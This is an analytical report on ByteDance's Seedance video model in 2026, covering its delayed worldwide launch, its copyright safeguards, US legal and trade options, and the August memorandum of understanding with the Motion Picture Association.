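ByteDance had planned to offer Seedance worldwide in mid-March. Businesses would have used it through BytePlus, and consumers outside China would have had a separate app, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*. On 14 March, The Information cited two people with direct knowledge in reporting that ByteDance had put the launch on hold because of its copyright disputes with studios and streaming companies. ByteDance's lawyers were looking for legal problems while its engineers added safeguards.

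Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but Caixin confirmed the suspension two days later through its own sources close to the company. This is the best evidence that the studios' pressure changed ByteDance's plans, but it depends on anonymous sources, and ByteDance did not respond to either news organization before publication.

A shortage of computing power could also have delayed the launch. On 11 February, a day before the model's official release, Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 may open its API as early as after the holiday* (2026) named a lack of stable computing capacity as a possible obstacle to opening the API. It gave 24 February as the earliest expected date, based on information from a merchant close to ByteDance.

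ByteDance's terms for business customers in China help distinguish between the two explanations. The Decoder reported that a customer had to commit at least 10 million yuan ($1.45 million) before negotiations could begin, and could distribute its videos only within China. A shortage of computing capacity might explain the high minimum. But a video takes the same computing power to make wherever people watch it, so the limit on distribution suggests legal caution. The limit also reduced the risk that a customer's clip would reach viewers in the United States and infringe a US copyright there.

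The pause was short. By 25 March, eleven days after The Information's report, CapCut had begun offering Seedance to some paying users in seven countries. ByteDance called this version "Dreamina Seedance 2.0". The dates below come mostly from updates to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model and product | Places |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Seedance 2.0 test version in Jimeng | China |
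| 12 February | Official launch of Seedance 2.0 | China |
| By 25 March | Seedance 2.0 in CapCut | Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico |
| 25 March | Seedance 2.0 in CapCut | More markets in Africa, South America and the Middle East |
| 28 March | Seedance 2.0 in CapCut | More markets in those regions, and some in Europe |
| 31 March | Seedance 2.0 in CapCut | Japan |
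| 7 April | Seedance 2.0 in CapCut | United States |
| Early August | Seedance 2.5 in CapCut | Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America |

American customers therefore got the model about three weeks after the planned worldwide launch. ByteDance never publicly explained why they had to wait longer than customers in Brazil or Japan. Legal risk is the most natural explanation, but a company with limited capacity might also postpone a large market. Stronger evidence for legal risk is that BytePlus opened its API to businesses in more than 100 countries but at first left out the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. A capacity shortage would not easily explain why BytePlus could serve so many countries but not the United States.

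ByteDance also had a commercial reason not to wait much longer. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had just announced it would close Sora, a competing video service.

On 31 July, CapCut announced Seedance 2.5, which can generate clips of up to 30 seconds from as many as 50 references, and again left the United States out of the first release. It did include American subscribers in the release of ByteDance's new image model, Seedream 5.0 Pro (CapCut, *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5*, 2026). The difference may reflect legal caution about video, although video also takes far more computing power to generate than images.

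### What the new safeguards covered

CapCut announced on X that it was releasing Seedance with "firm safeguards", according to Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance quietly rolls out Seedance 2.0 globally* (2026). Before the release, ByteDance's safety and intellectual property teams tested the model with an outside red-teaming partner, a firm that tries to break a system's protections. CapCut blocked videos made from images or footage with real faces, as well as prompts and source material that broke its rules. It also reviewed each generated clip before the user saw it.

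BytePlus offered business customers a library of more than 10,000 virtual people to use instead of real faces. Customers could also use a real person's face with that person's explicit permission.

CapCut visibly labeled its videos as AI-generated. It also attached C2PA Content Credentials, an industry-standard record of a file's origin that other platforms could read, and added an invisible watermark intended to let ByteDance recognize a clip even after someone had altered it or posted it elsewhere.

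These marks could help a studio prove where a clip came from, though none of them prevents infringement. A label is easy to crop out, and uploading a video to another site often removes the attached information. The invisible watermark may last longer, but CapCut described it as a tool for its own use. A studio might therefore need ByteDance's cooperation, or a court order, to have a disputed clip checked.

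In China, paying users complained in March that Seedance's filters were rejecting harmless prompts much more often, The Decoder reported. The Next Web described tests in which creative prompts still produced "likeness-adjacent" characters that evoked a protected figure without exactly reproducing it. An inexact copy can still infringe if it is substantially similar to the original, so a filter that only blocks famous names would leave ByteDance exposed to infringement claims.

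The safeguards also did not address training. Several studios had demanded that ByteDance stop training on their works, but CapCut's announcement contained no such commitment. Blocking clips of Superman is cheaper than retraining a model without him, and it reduces the risk of copyright claims over the model's output in countries where ByteDance wants customers. The threat of a lawsuit over training is weaker because US law probably does not cover training done entirely in China.

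### The senators' letter

On 17 March, US senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. They told him to shut down Seedance immediately and to "excise unlicensed intellectual property from its data holdings" (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2026, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*). They dismissed the company's promise of safeguards as "a delay tactic". As an example of the harm, they cited a user's claim to have copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents.

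The letter cannot have caused the postponement, which The Information had reported three days earlier. IPWatchdog's *Senators Blackburn, Welch Call for AI Video Apps to Cease IP Infringement* (2026) also says the pause was reported before the letter. The senators accused ByteDance of "introducing Seedance 2.0 into American markets", but ByteDance did not offer the model in the US until April.

As individual senators, Blackburn and Welch could not order ByteDance to withdraw a product, but Blackburn signed as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which can hold hearings and seek subpoenas. Subpoenas would be much easier to enforce against ByteDance Inc. in California than against the parent company. Congress can also pass laws, and ByteDance had lost control of TikTok's US app only two months earlier because of the 2024 law.

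A new law in response to Seedance was unlikely in March. The senators did not announce a bill with their letter. Senator Peter Welch's office mentioned a copyright bill that the two had introduced in December, but that bill would make registration easier for visual artists and has little to do with Chinese AI models.

ByteDance does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. It expanded the CapCut release eight days later and brought Seedance to the United States three weeks after the senators told it to shut the model down. Opinion articles such as the Washington Examiner's *China is coming for all of America's IP* (21 May 2026) continued to urge Washington to act. The letter may have strengthened the case within ByteDance for filters, but no public evidence shows that it did, and ByteDance did not meet its main demand.

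### Actors and other creative groups

SAG-AFTRA, which could not enforce the studios' copyrights, condemned what it called "blatant infringement" and said it stood with the studios. iAfrica reported that the Human Artistry Campaign, which Hollywood unions and trade groups support, called Seedance an attack on creators around the world. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which lobbies for copyright owners, accused ByteDance on 13 February of releasing the service with "zero copyright guardrails".

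These groups could damage ByteDance's reputation with the filmmakers it hoped to sell to. Their influence on the product is harder to establish. CapCut's ban on real faces fits SAG-AFTRA's complaint about its members' likenesses, but ByteDance had introduced a similar rule in China before the union complained. It had also faced complaints about likenesses in China from people other than Pan. After AI-generated fight scenes featuring the Hong Kong actor Stephen Chow spread online, his agent publicly asked whether they infringed Chow's rights, Sixth Tone reported.

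### Takedown notices and app stores

A studio can get a clip removed from X, YouTube or TikTok without ByteDance's cooperation. Section 512(c) of the Copyright Act protects a website from paying damages over its users' uploads if it meets certain conditions, including prompt removal when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. The notice must identify the original work and the infringing clip. The Ninth Circuit held in *Lenz v. Universal* (2015) that an owner must consider whether the clip is fair use before sending the notice. If the user objects, the website can restore the clip after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues the user.

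The procedure works for any clip that Americans can watch, even if the user made it in China. But it removes clips one at a time, and the best-known Seedance videos had millions of views within days. YouTube's automatic matching system, Content ID, is designed to find copied footage and sound, so it would often miss a new scene with Darth Vader that contains no frame from a *Star Wars* film.

Ignoring a notice is also less risky for a website now that *Cox v. Sony* has narrowed contributory liability. Large platforms still have reasons to comply, including the risk of other copyright claims and their business with the studios.

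The MPA was monitoring social media for Seedance clips in February, so its members had the information they needed to send notices. Neither the studios nor the platforms appear to have published figures for notices about Seedance. A studio could also have used section 512(h), which lets a copyright owner subpoena a user's identity without first filing a lawsuit. That could have helped Netflix identify who ran the accounts that posted *Bridgerton*-style videos.

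Apple and Google could put much more pressure on ByteDance by removing CapCut, which has more than 400 million monthly users worldwide. They removed it from their US stores in January 2025, along with TikTok, when the law requiring ByteDance to give up TikTok took effect. They restored both apps in February, after the Trump administration assured them it would not penalize them. A studio's complaint gives the companies much less reason to act than a federal law with heavy fines. No studio is known to have asked Apple or Google to remove CapCut over Seedance.

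### American companies that offer Seedance

A studio could sue an American company that offers Seedance to its own customers. The studio could serve the lawsuit without using the Hague Convention, and the company could not seriously contest jurisdiction in its home state. The company would also have to produce its records of prompts and finished clips, which would show what ordinary customers made.

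Several candidates appeared in the spring. No Film School's *Sony Joins Revolt Against Seedance 2.0 Over AI Copyright Infringement* links to an article announcing that the model was available on Runway, an AI video company in New York. In April, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Launch Alters AI Video Landscape and Market Dynamics* (Miller, 2026) reported that Venice.ai was offering it for anonymous use. That report should be treated with some caution because it gave the resolution as 1080p, while BytePlus limited its own API to 720p at the time. Higgsfield also offered the model.

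These companies did not train Seedance, so a studio could sue them only over the output. Each would probably argue that its customer or ByteDance had made the copy, and *Cox* would strengthen its defense against a contributory claim. ByteDance might have to cover the company's legal costs under their agreement, which would put indirect pressure on ByteDance. But the studio would not obtain ByteDance's training records from a company that only sends it prompts.

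Netflix had asked ByteDance to cut off such providers, but no studio is known to have sued or written to one over Seedance. It would have made sense for studios to wait to see whether ByteDance would apply its filters to these providers, since that one change could cover them all.

### The US Trade Representative's lists

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements and investigates unfair trade practices, publishes two annual lists of intellectual property problems. Its Special 301 Report covers countries, and its Notorious Markets List covers websites, apps and physical markets. A listing can embarrass a government or a company and be a step toward sanctions, although it is not a court ruling.

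The USTR must identify countries that deny "adequate and effective" protection for intellectual property. It names the worst offenders Priority Foreign Countries and can then investigate them under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. If it finds an unfair practice, it can impose tariffs on the country's goods or restrict its services. The Priority Watch List is a step below and carries no automatic penalty.

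Written comments for the 2026 report were due by 28 January, two weeks before Seedance launched, according to King & Spalding. The International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), a coalition of copyright trade groups that includes the MPA, filed its comments on the due date. IIPA's *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2026) recommended keeping China on the Priority Watch List, mainly because of piracy and restrictions on foreign films. The agency held a hearing on 18 February and accepted further comments from witnesses until 25 February. Witnesses could have raised Seedance then, but no MPA comment naming ByteDance has come to light.

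The Special 301 report, released on 30 April, kept China on the Priority Watch List and named Vietnam as the only Priority Foreign Country (USTR, 2026). The senators had cited China's listing in their letter, but China had been on the list for years, so the 2026 listing was not a response to Seedance. On AI, the report supports voluntary licensing and says the United States "continues to monitor copyright issues", according to the excerpt in Piracy Monitor's *USTR 2026 Special 301 report details IPR concerns*. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement on USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) mentions neither ByteDance nor AI.

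The United States can act against China without a new listing. USTR's *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) describes an investigation the agency opened in October 2025 into whether China had kept its promises in the 2020 Phase One trade agreement, including those on intellectual property. To use that investigation over Seedance, the agency would have to connect ByteDance's conduct to a failure by the Chinese government. New tariffs would also fall mainly on exporters of physical goods unrelated to AI video.

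Earlier US tariffs on China give little reason to expect trade pressure to work. The United States imposed them after a 2018 investigation found that China was pressuring foreign companies to hand over technology. In 2024, the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded that the practices had continued and in some cases worsened.

The Notorious Markets List would have been a more direct way to pressure ByteDance because it names individual services, although a listing is not a finding that a service has broken the law. Earlier editions included WeChat over counterfeit goods sold through the app, even though WeChat also has lawful uses, so Seedance's lawful uses might not have kept it off the list.

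The timing was again wrong for the studios. *MPA's Response to USTR's Request on the 2025 Special 301 Out-of-Cycle Review* (2025), the Motion Picture Association's submission for the latest Notorious Markets List, dates from 2 October 2025, four months before the launch. The USTR (2026) published the list on 3 March, focusing on pirated sports broadcasts and counterfeit merchandise. In *MPA Statement on USTR's 2025 Notorious Markets List* (2026), Rivkin thanked the agency for including more than 15 offenders that the MPA had identified but did not mention ByteDance.

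The agency began collecting submissions for the next edition in August, with a focus on high-quality counterfeits, according to ModernAction's *2026 Review of Notorious Markets for Counterfeiting and Piracy* (2026). The MPA and ByteDance signed their memorandum of understanding the same month. Engadget's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* quotes Rivkin describing "constructive engagement" with the company. This engagement made a hostile filing much less likely, and none has been reported.

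### An import ban and the problem of digital goods

Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the US International Trade Commission (ITC) order customs officers to block imports that infringe a registered US copyright. The procedure would suit a dispute with a foreign developer because the commission can exclude goods without personal jurisdiction over their maker. It usually decides a case in about a year and a half. The commission can also issue cease-and-desist orders. Unlike the studios' cease-and-desist letters, these orders are binding, and violating one carries a penalty of up to $100,000 a day or twice the value of the goods, whichever is greater. The commission does not award damages.

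The obstacle is that section 337 applies to "articles", and customers receive Seedance's videos over the internet. *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) began when the maker of Invisalign braces complained about a competitor that designed its braces partly in Pakistan. Staff there created digital models of a patient's teeth and sent them electronically to Texas, where the competitor used them to print physical molds for the braces. The commission decided that the models were articles and ordered the competitor to stop importing them.

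The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the commission's decisions, reversed that order by two votes to one. It held that "articles" means "material things" and does not include electronic data. The majority relied on dictionaries from when Congress wrote the law, and on remedies such as seizure at the border that make little sense for a data transmission. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted the law to cover new forms of unfair trade. The MPA, then called the Motion Picture Association of America, had supported the commission because a ruling for the commission could have given the studios a new way to fight foreign piracy.

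*ClearCorrect* almost certainly rules out an import ban on Seedance, because the clips and API responses sent to the US from servers abroad are electronic data, not physical articles. A hard drive containing the model's weights would be a physical article, but ByteDance doesn't need to ship one. To get a ban, the studios would need Congress to amend section 337 or the courts to overrule *ClearCorrect*. No studio is known to have filed a complaint with the commission over Seedance.

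## The August 2026 agreement between ByteDance and the studios' association

On 17 August 2026, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a document recording what two parties intend to do together. The announcement came just under six months after the MPA's cease-and-desist letter. By then, ByteDance had launched Seedance in the United States, and no studio had sued it over the model.

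### What the two sides announced

The MOU covers Seedance, Seedream and similar models for generating video and images. The parties described it as "a shared framework to maintain strong guardrails", according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), which closely follows the joint press release. They listed TikTok, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others", as services that offer the models.

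Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, credited months of talks with producing "meaningful guardrails on Seedance and Seedream" and said both sides were determined "to further fortify" them. John Rogovin, the ByteDance general counsel who had received several of the studios' letters in February, said that "responsible innovation in AI goes hand in hand with meaningful protections for rightsholders". Neither man mentioned the accusation of mass infringement, and Rogovin admitted no wrongdoing.

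The MPA called the agreement "global", and the parties promised to protect creative content in markets worldwide, which is wider than the reach of a US copyright injunction. But the list of services doesn't name Doubao and Jimeng, the main Chinese outlets, or BytePlus, which supplies outside providers of the kind Netflix wanted ByteDance to cut off. The list's "among others" may cover those services, but the announcement doesn't make this clear.

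The TikTok joint venture is a more surprising inclusion, because ByteDance holds only a minority stake in it and the release quotes nobody from the venture. A contract normally binds only the companies that agree to it, so ByteDance might have to impose the guardrails through its terms for supplying the models. The venture is also another possible defendant. If it lets Americans generate infringing clips, a studio could bring an output claim against it without having to serve a company abroad or establish jurisdiction over one.

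### The talks and the July releases

The Motion Picture Association (MPA)'s February letter concerned Seedance 2.0 and the image model Seedream 5.0 Lite, and talks began shortly afterward. The MPA's *Fostering Responsible Innovation* says that ByteDance has since taken the association's feedback and added new guardrails. Some of the changes therefore came before the agreement, which the parties said "formalizes" the progress of recent months.

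As evidence of that progress, they cited Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, which ByteDance released in July. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* also reports that both models have the more advanced protections. At the top of its launch post for Seedance 2.5, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), ByteDance instead highlights longer clips, more reference material and more precise editing.

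A user of Seedance 2.5 can upload 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips for a single generation, more than three times as many files as Seedance 2.0 accepted. The user can also extend a finished video several times. A protected character might appear in any of the uploads or enter during a later extension, so a filter that checks only the first prompt would not be enough.

American customers may not have had access to the video model with stronger protections when the parties announced the MOU. CapCut had left the United States out of the first release of Seedance 2.5, and ByteDance said the stronger protections were in "newer versions" of its models, Business Standard reported. ByteDance could apply some of the same checks to Seedance 2.0, for example by screening prompts before they reach the model, but it has not said publicly whether it has.

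### What the public terms leave out

The parties did not describe the guardrails. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that outsiders therefore cannot assess them and that ByteDance could loosen them quietly. The table compares the studios' demands in February with what the parties made public in August.

| Subject | Demand in February | Public statements in August |
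|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Effective filters against protected characters | "Strong" and "meaningful" guardrails, not described |
| Verification | Written confirmation of specific steps | No audit, reporting duty or performance target |
| Existing clips | Removal, from Paramount and Netflix | Not mentioned |
| Training | No use of the studios' works; disclosure of datasets | Not mentioned |
| Penalties | Netflix threatened to sue | Not mentioned |
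| Licenses and payment | No fee reported | Not mentioned |
| Past infringement | Studios reserved or threatened claims | No release of claims and no promise not to sue |

The agreement's private text may contain more. In February the MPA had asked for what the European Commission's IP Helpdesk called "clearer and verifiable measures", and ByteDance may have given the MPA test results or technical details in confidence. The MPA says it still monitors for infringement, but it could do that without an agreement.

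Some press accounts described the MOU as broader than the announcement supports. TheWrap called it a framework for how the models "can pull from" existing films and series, which sounds like a license. The Chinese technology site IT168 wrote that the measures would address training and offer a clearer path to licensing, but it also listed oversight, dispute handling and the scope of any authorization as unsettled. In their statements, neither Rivkin nor Rogovin mentioned permission to use films for training or any other purpose.

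Competitors that jointly fix their license fees risk breaking US antitrust law, so a trade association whose members compete with one another has a legal reason to leave prices out. Each studio can negotiate its own license with ByteDance much more safely. The absence of payment from the MOU therefore doesn't prove that the studios gave up on being paid.

### Whether the memorandum binds ByteDance

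Under ordinary US contract law, whether a court will enforce a memorandum of understanding depends on whether the parties intended to commit themselves and whether the terms are definite enough to apply. The document's title does not decide the question. Companies often use such memoranda to record shared aims before they negotiate a detailed contract, and many state that they are not bound.

A short, informal document can pass that test. In *Facebook v. Pacific Northwest Software* (2011), the Ninth Circuit enforced a handwritten settlement of less than two pages between Facebook and the Winklevoss twins, who had accused Facebook's founder of stealing their idea. The parties wrote that it was binding and set out what each side would receive. The public terms of the ByteDance MOU are much vaguer. A judge could not easily decide whether a guardrail was "strong", or how many clips of Spider-Man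 would amount to a breach.

The clearest reported commitment is to keep cooperating. MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) also describes the MOU this way. Even that kind of promise can have some legal force. In *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins* (2002), a California appeals court held that a company can be liable for breaking an agreement to negotiate. But the other side can recover only what it spent in reliance on the negotiations, not the value of a final deal, so any recovery would be trivial for the MPA.

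A binding MOU with an arbitration clause would be far more useful. China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty that requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards except on limited grounds. An award against a Beijing-based ByteDance company would therefore avoid the reciprocity problem that a US judgment faces in China. Neither side has mentioned arbitration, and the MPA would probably have advertised enforceable terms if it had obtained them.

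### Whether the MPA could give up its members' claims

Only the studios can sue over their copyrights, so the MPA cannot release those claims on its own. Each studio would have to sign the release or authorize the MPA to sign for it. The same applies to an exclusive license, which section 204(a) of the Copyright Act requires the owner or its authorized agent to put in writing.

The MPA's authority to act for a studio has to come from that studio, not from the MPA's own description of its role. Similarly, TikTok's lawyer needed authority from each defendant in *Puris v. TikTok*. If ByteDance wanted protection from a lawsuit, its lawyers would have insisted on signatures from all seven members. Rogovin thanked "the MPA and its members" for their engagement, which shows that studios took part in the talks but not that any of them released a claim.

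The studios also lose little by waiting. A copyright owner has three years to sue, so a studio could file a claim over an infringement from April 2026 as late as April 2029. In *Petrella v. MGM* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a judge cannot reject a claim for damages as unreasonably late if it was filed within the three years. ByteDance could still argue that a studio had misled it into believing there would be no lawsuit, and it might cite the friendly statements of August. That defense would be difficult as long as the MPA says publicly that it stands "ready to take them on" when anyone infringes its members' copyrights.

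In a later case, Federal Rule of Evidence 408 would generally prevent a studio from using the settlement talks to prove a disputed claim, so it could not, for example, quote an apology that ByteDance's lawyers had offered while trying to reach a compromise. Rule 407 similarly restricts the use of later safety improvements to prove earlier misconduct, but allows them as evidence of disputed control. If ByteDance denied having the control that vicarious liability requires, a studio could therefore cite the company's new filters as evidence of it.

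### Evidence that the guardrails work

The most direct public evidence favors ByteDance. According to WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, Deadline reported in August that research had found Seedance 2.5 to be "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. WorldPing's short summary gives no success rate and does not identify the researchers, so it supports the claim that the model had improved but cannot be used to estimate how often the filters fail.

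A useful test would try several ways of generating the same character. Blocking the words "Darth Vader" is fairly simple, but a user might instead describe a tall man in a black helmet and cape, upload a film still, or start with a harmless clip and edit it. The test would also have to cover CapCut, Dreamina and outside providers separately, because each may apply different checks. The available descriptions of CapCut's filters, such as the one in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, date from the release of Seedance 2.0.

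No studio is known to have publicly accused ByteDance over Seedance between the announcement and early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the filters work, because a studio that found an infringing clip could now complain to ByteDance privately, and both sides had reasons to protect an agreement they had just praised. The MPA's continued monitoring suggests that it did not consider the problem solved.

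### Fast protection or promises nobody can check

On the favorable reading, the MOU gave the studios guardrails sooner than any court would have. It came 178 days after the MPA's letter. The studios suing MiniMax waited 248 days after filing their complaint for a ruling that only let the case continue. A preliminary injunction could have come faster, but only after the studios had brought the right ByteDance company into court. The guardrails also apply, at least on paper, in countries where the studios would otherwise have had to sue separately.

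The Next Web calls the MOU "a notable win" for an industry that had struggled to impose terms on AI companies, and expects the MPA to present it to other developers as a template. eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026) says the agreement could benefit both sides, since better safeguards could reduce ByteDance's legal and reputational risks as more people use its video tools.

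On a critical reading, the studios accepted the easier half of what they wanted. The Next Web describes output filters as a solvable engineering problem, but notes that they do nothing about films a developer has already trained on. It calls the MOU "a truce, not a settlement". eWeek also treats training, licensing and compensation as unresolved, and considers enforcement the real test of the agreement.

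The favorable reading is more convincing for new clips. ByteDance had commercial reasons to add filters, so the MPA cannot take all the credit for them, but the talks gave the studios a chance to influence what the filters blocked. No one has disclosed any gain for the studios on training. They may not have given up much either, because a US claim over training done in China was probably their weakest.

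If the MOU's guardrails work, Americans will generate fewer infringing clips in CapCut, and the studios will have less leverage when they ask ByteDance for payment or for the training data. They could still sue over clips from April to August, but ByteDance would be a more sympathetic defendant after fixing the problem with the industry's help. If the guardrails fail, ByteDance will find it hard to claim that it did not know what the studios wanted it to block.

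### Performers and other copyright owners

The announcement concerns intellectual property in film and television and does not mention actors' faces or voices, which the MPA has no power to bargain over. SAG-AFTRA was not a party to the MOU and does not appear to have commented on it publicly.

Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* quotes a February statement in which creative groups called "unauthorized deepfakes and voice clones of actors" a violation of personal autonomy and urged the authorities to use "every legal tool" against them. CapCut's ban on uploaded faces addresses part of that complaint, but the MOU gives actors no visible way to report a likeness that gets past the ban.

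Copyright owners outside the MPA have a similar problem. Lionsgate, which owns the *John Wick* films, is not a member, and neither are the Japanese publishers whose characters prompted their government's inquiry. Someone has to decide which characters a filter should recognize. The seven member studios now have a way to tell ByteDance which ones to include, while an independent animator would probably have to notice the copying and then send a complaint. The MOU does not help the YouTube creators suing ByteDance Inc. over an older model, because their claims concern how the company obtained its training videos.

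### Suing Midjourney and licensing OpenAI

The studios dealt differently with two American developers. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own lawsuit that September. Because Midjourney is based in San Francisco, the studios avoid disputes over jurisdiction, service in China and where a US judgment could be enforced, and they can demand its training records through ordinary discovery. Midjourney has pleaded fair use, and no judgment or settlement in either case is known as of early December 2026. The lawsuits may eventually produce a ruling on training, which the MOU cannot do, but after more than a year neither had led to an order requiring filters.

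The MPA criticized OpenAI in October 2025 for releasing its Sora 2 video model without adequate guardrails. Two months later, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI so that users of Sora and ChatGPT Images could generate them, as Ma and colleagues describe. Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to use OpenAI's technology on its own services, including Disney+. The deal excluded actors' likenesses and voices.

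That license let users make the kind of clip the MOU is meant to prevent, but on terms Disney had chosen. It depended on OpenAI staying in the video business, and the Motion Picture Association says OpenAI has since shut down Sora, the main product the license was written for.
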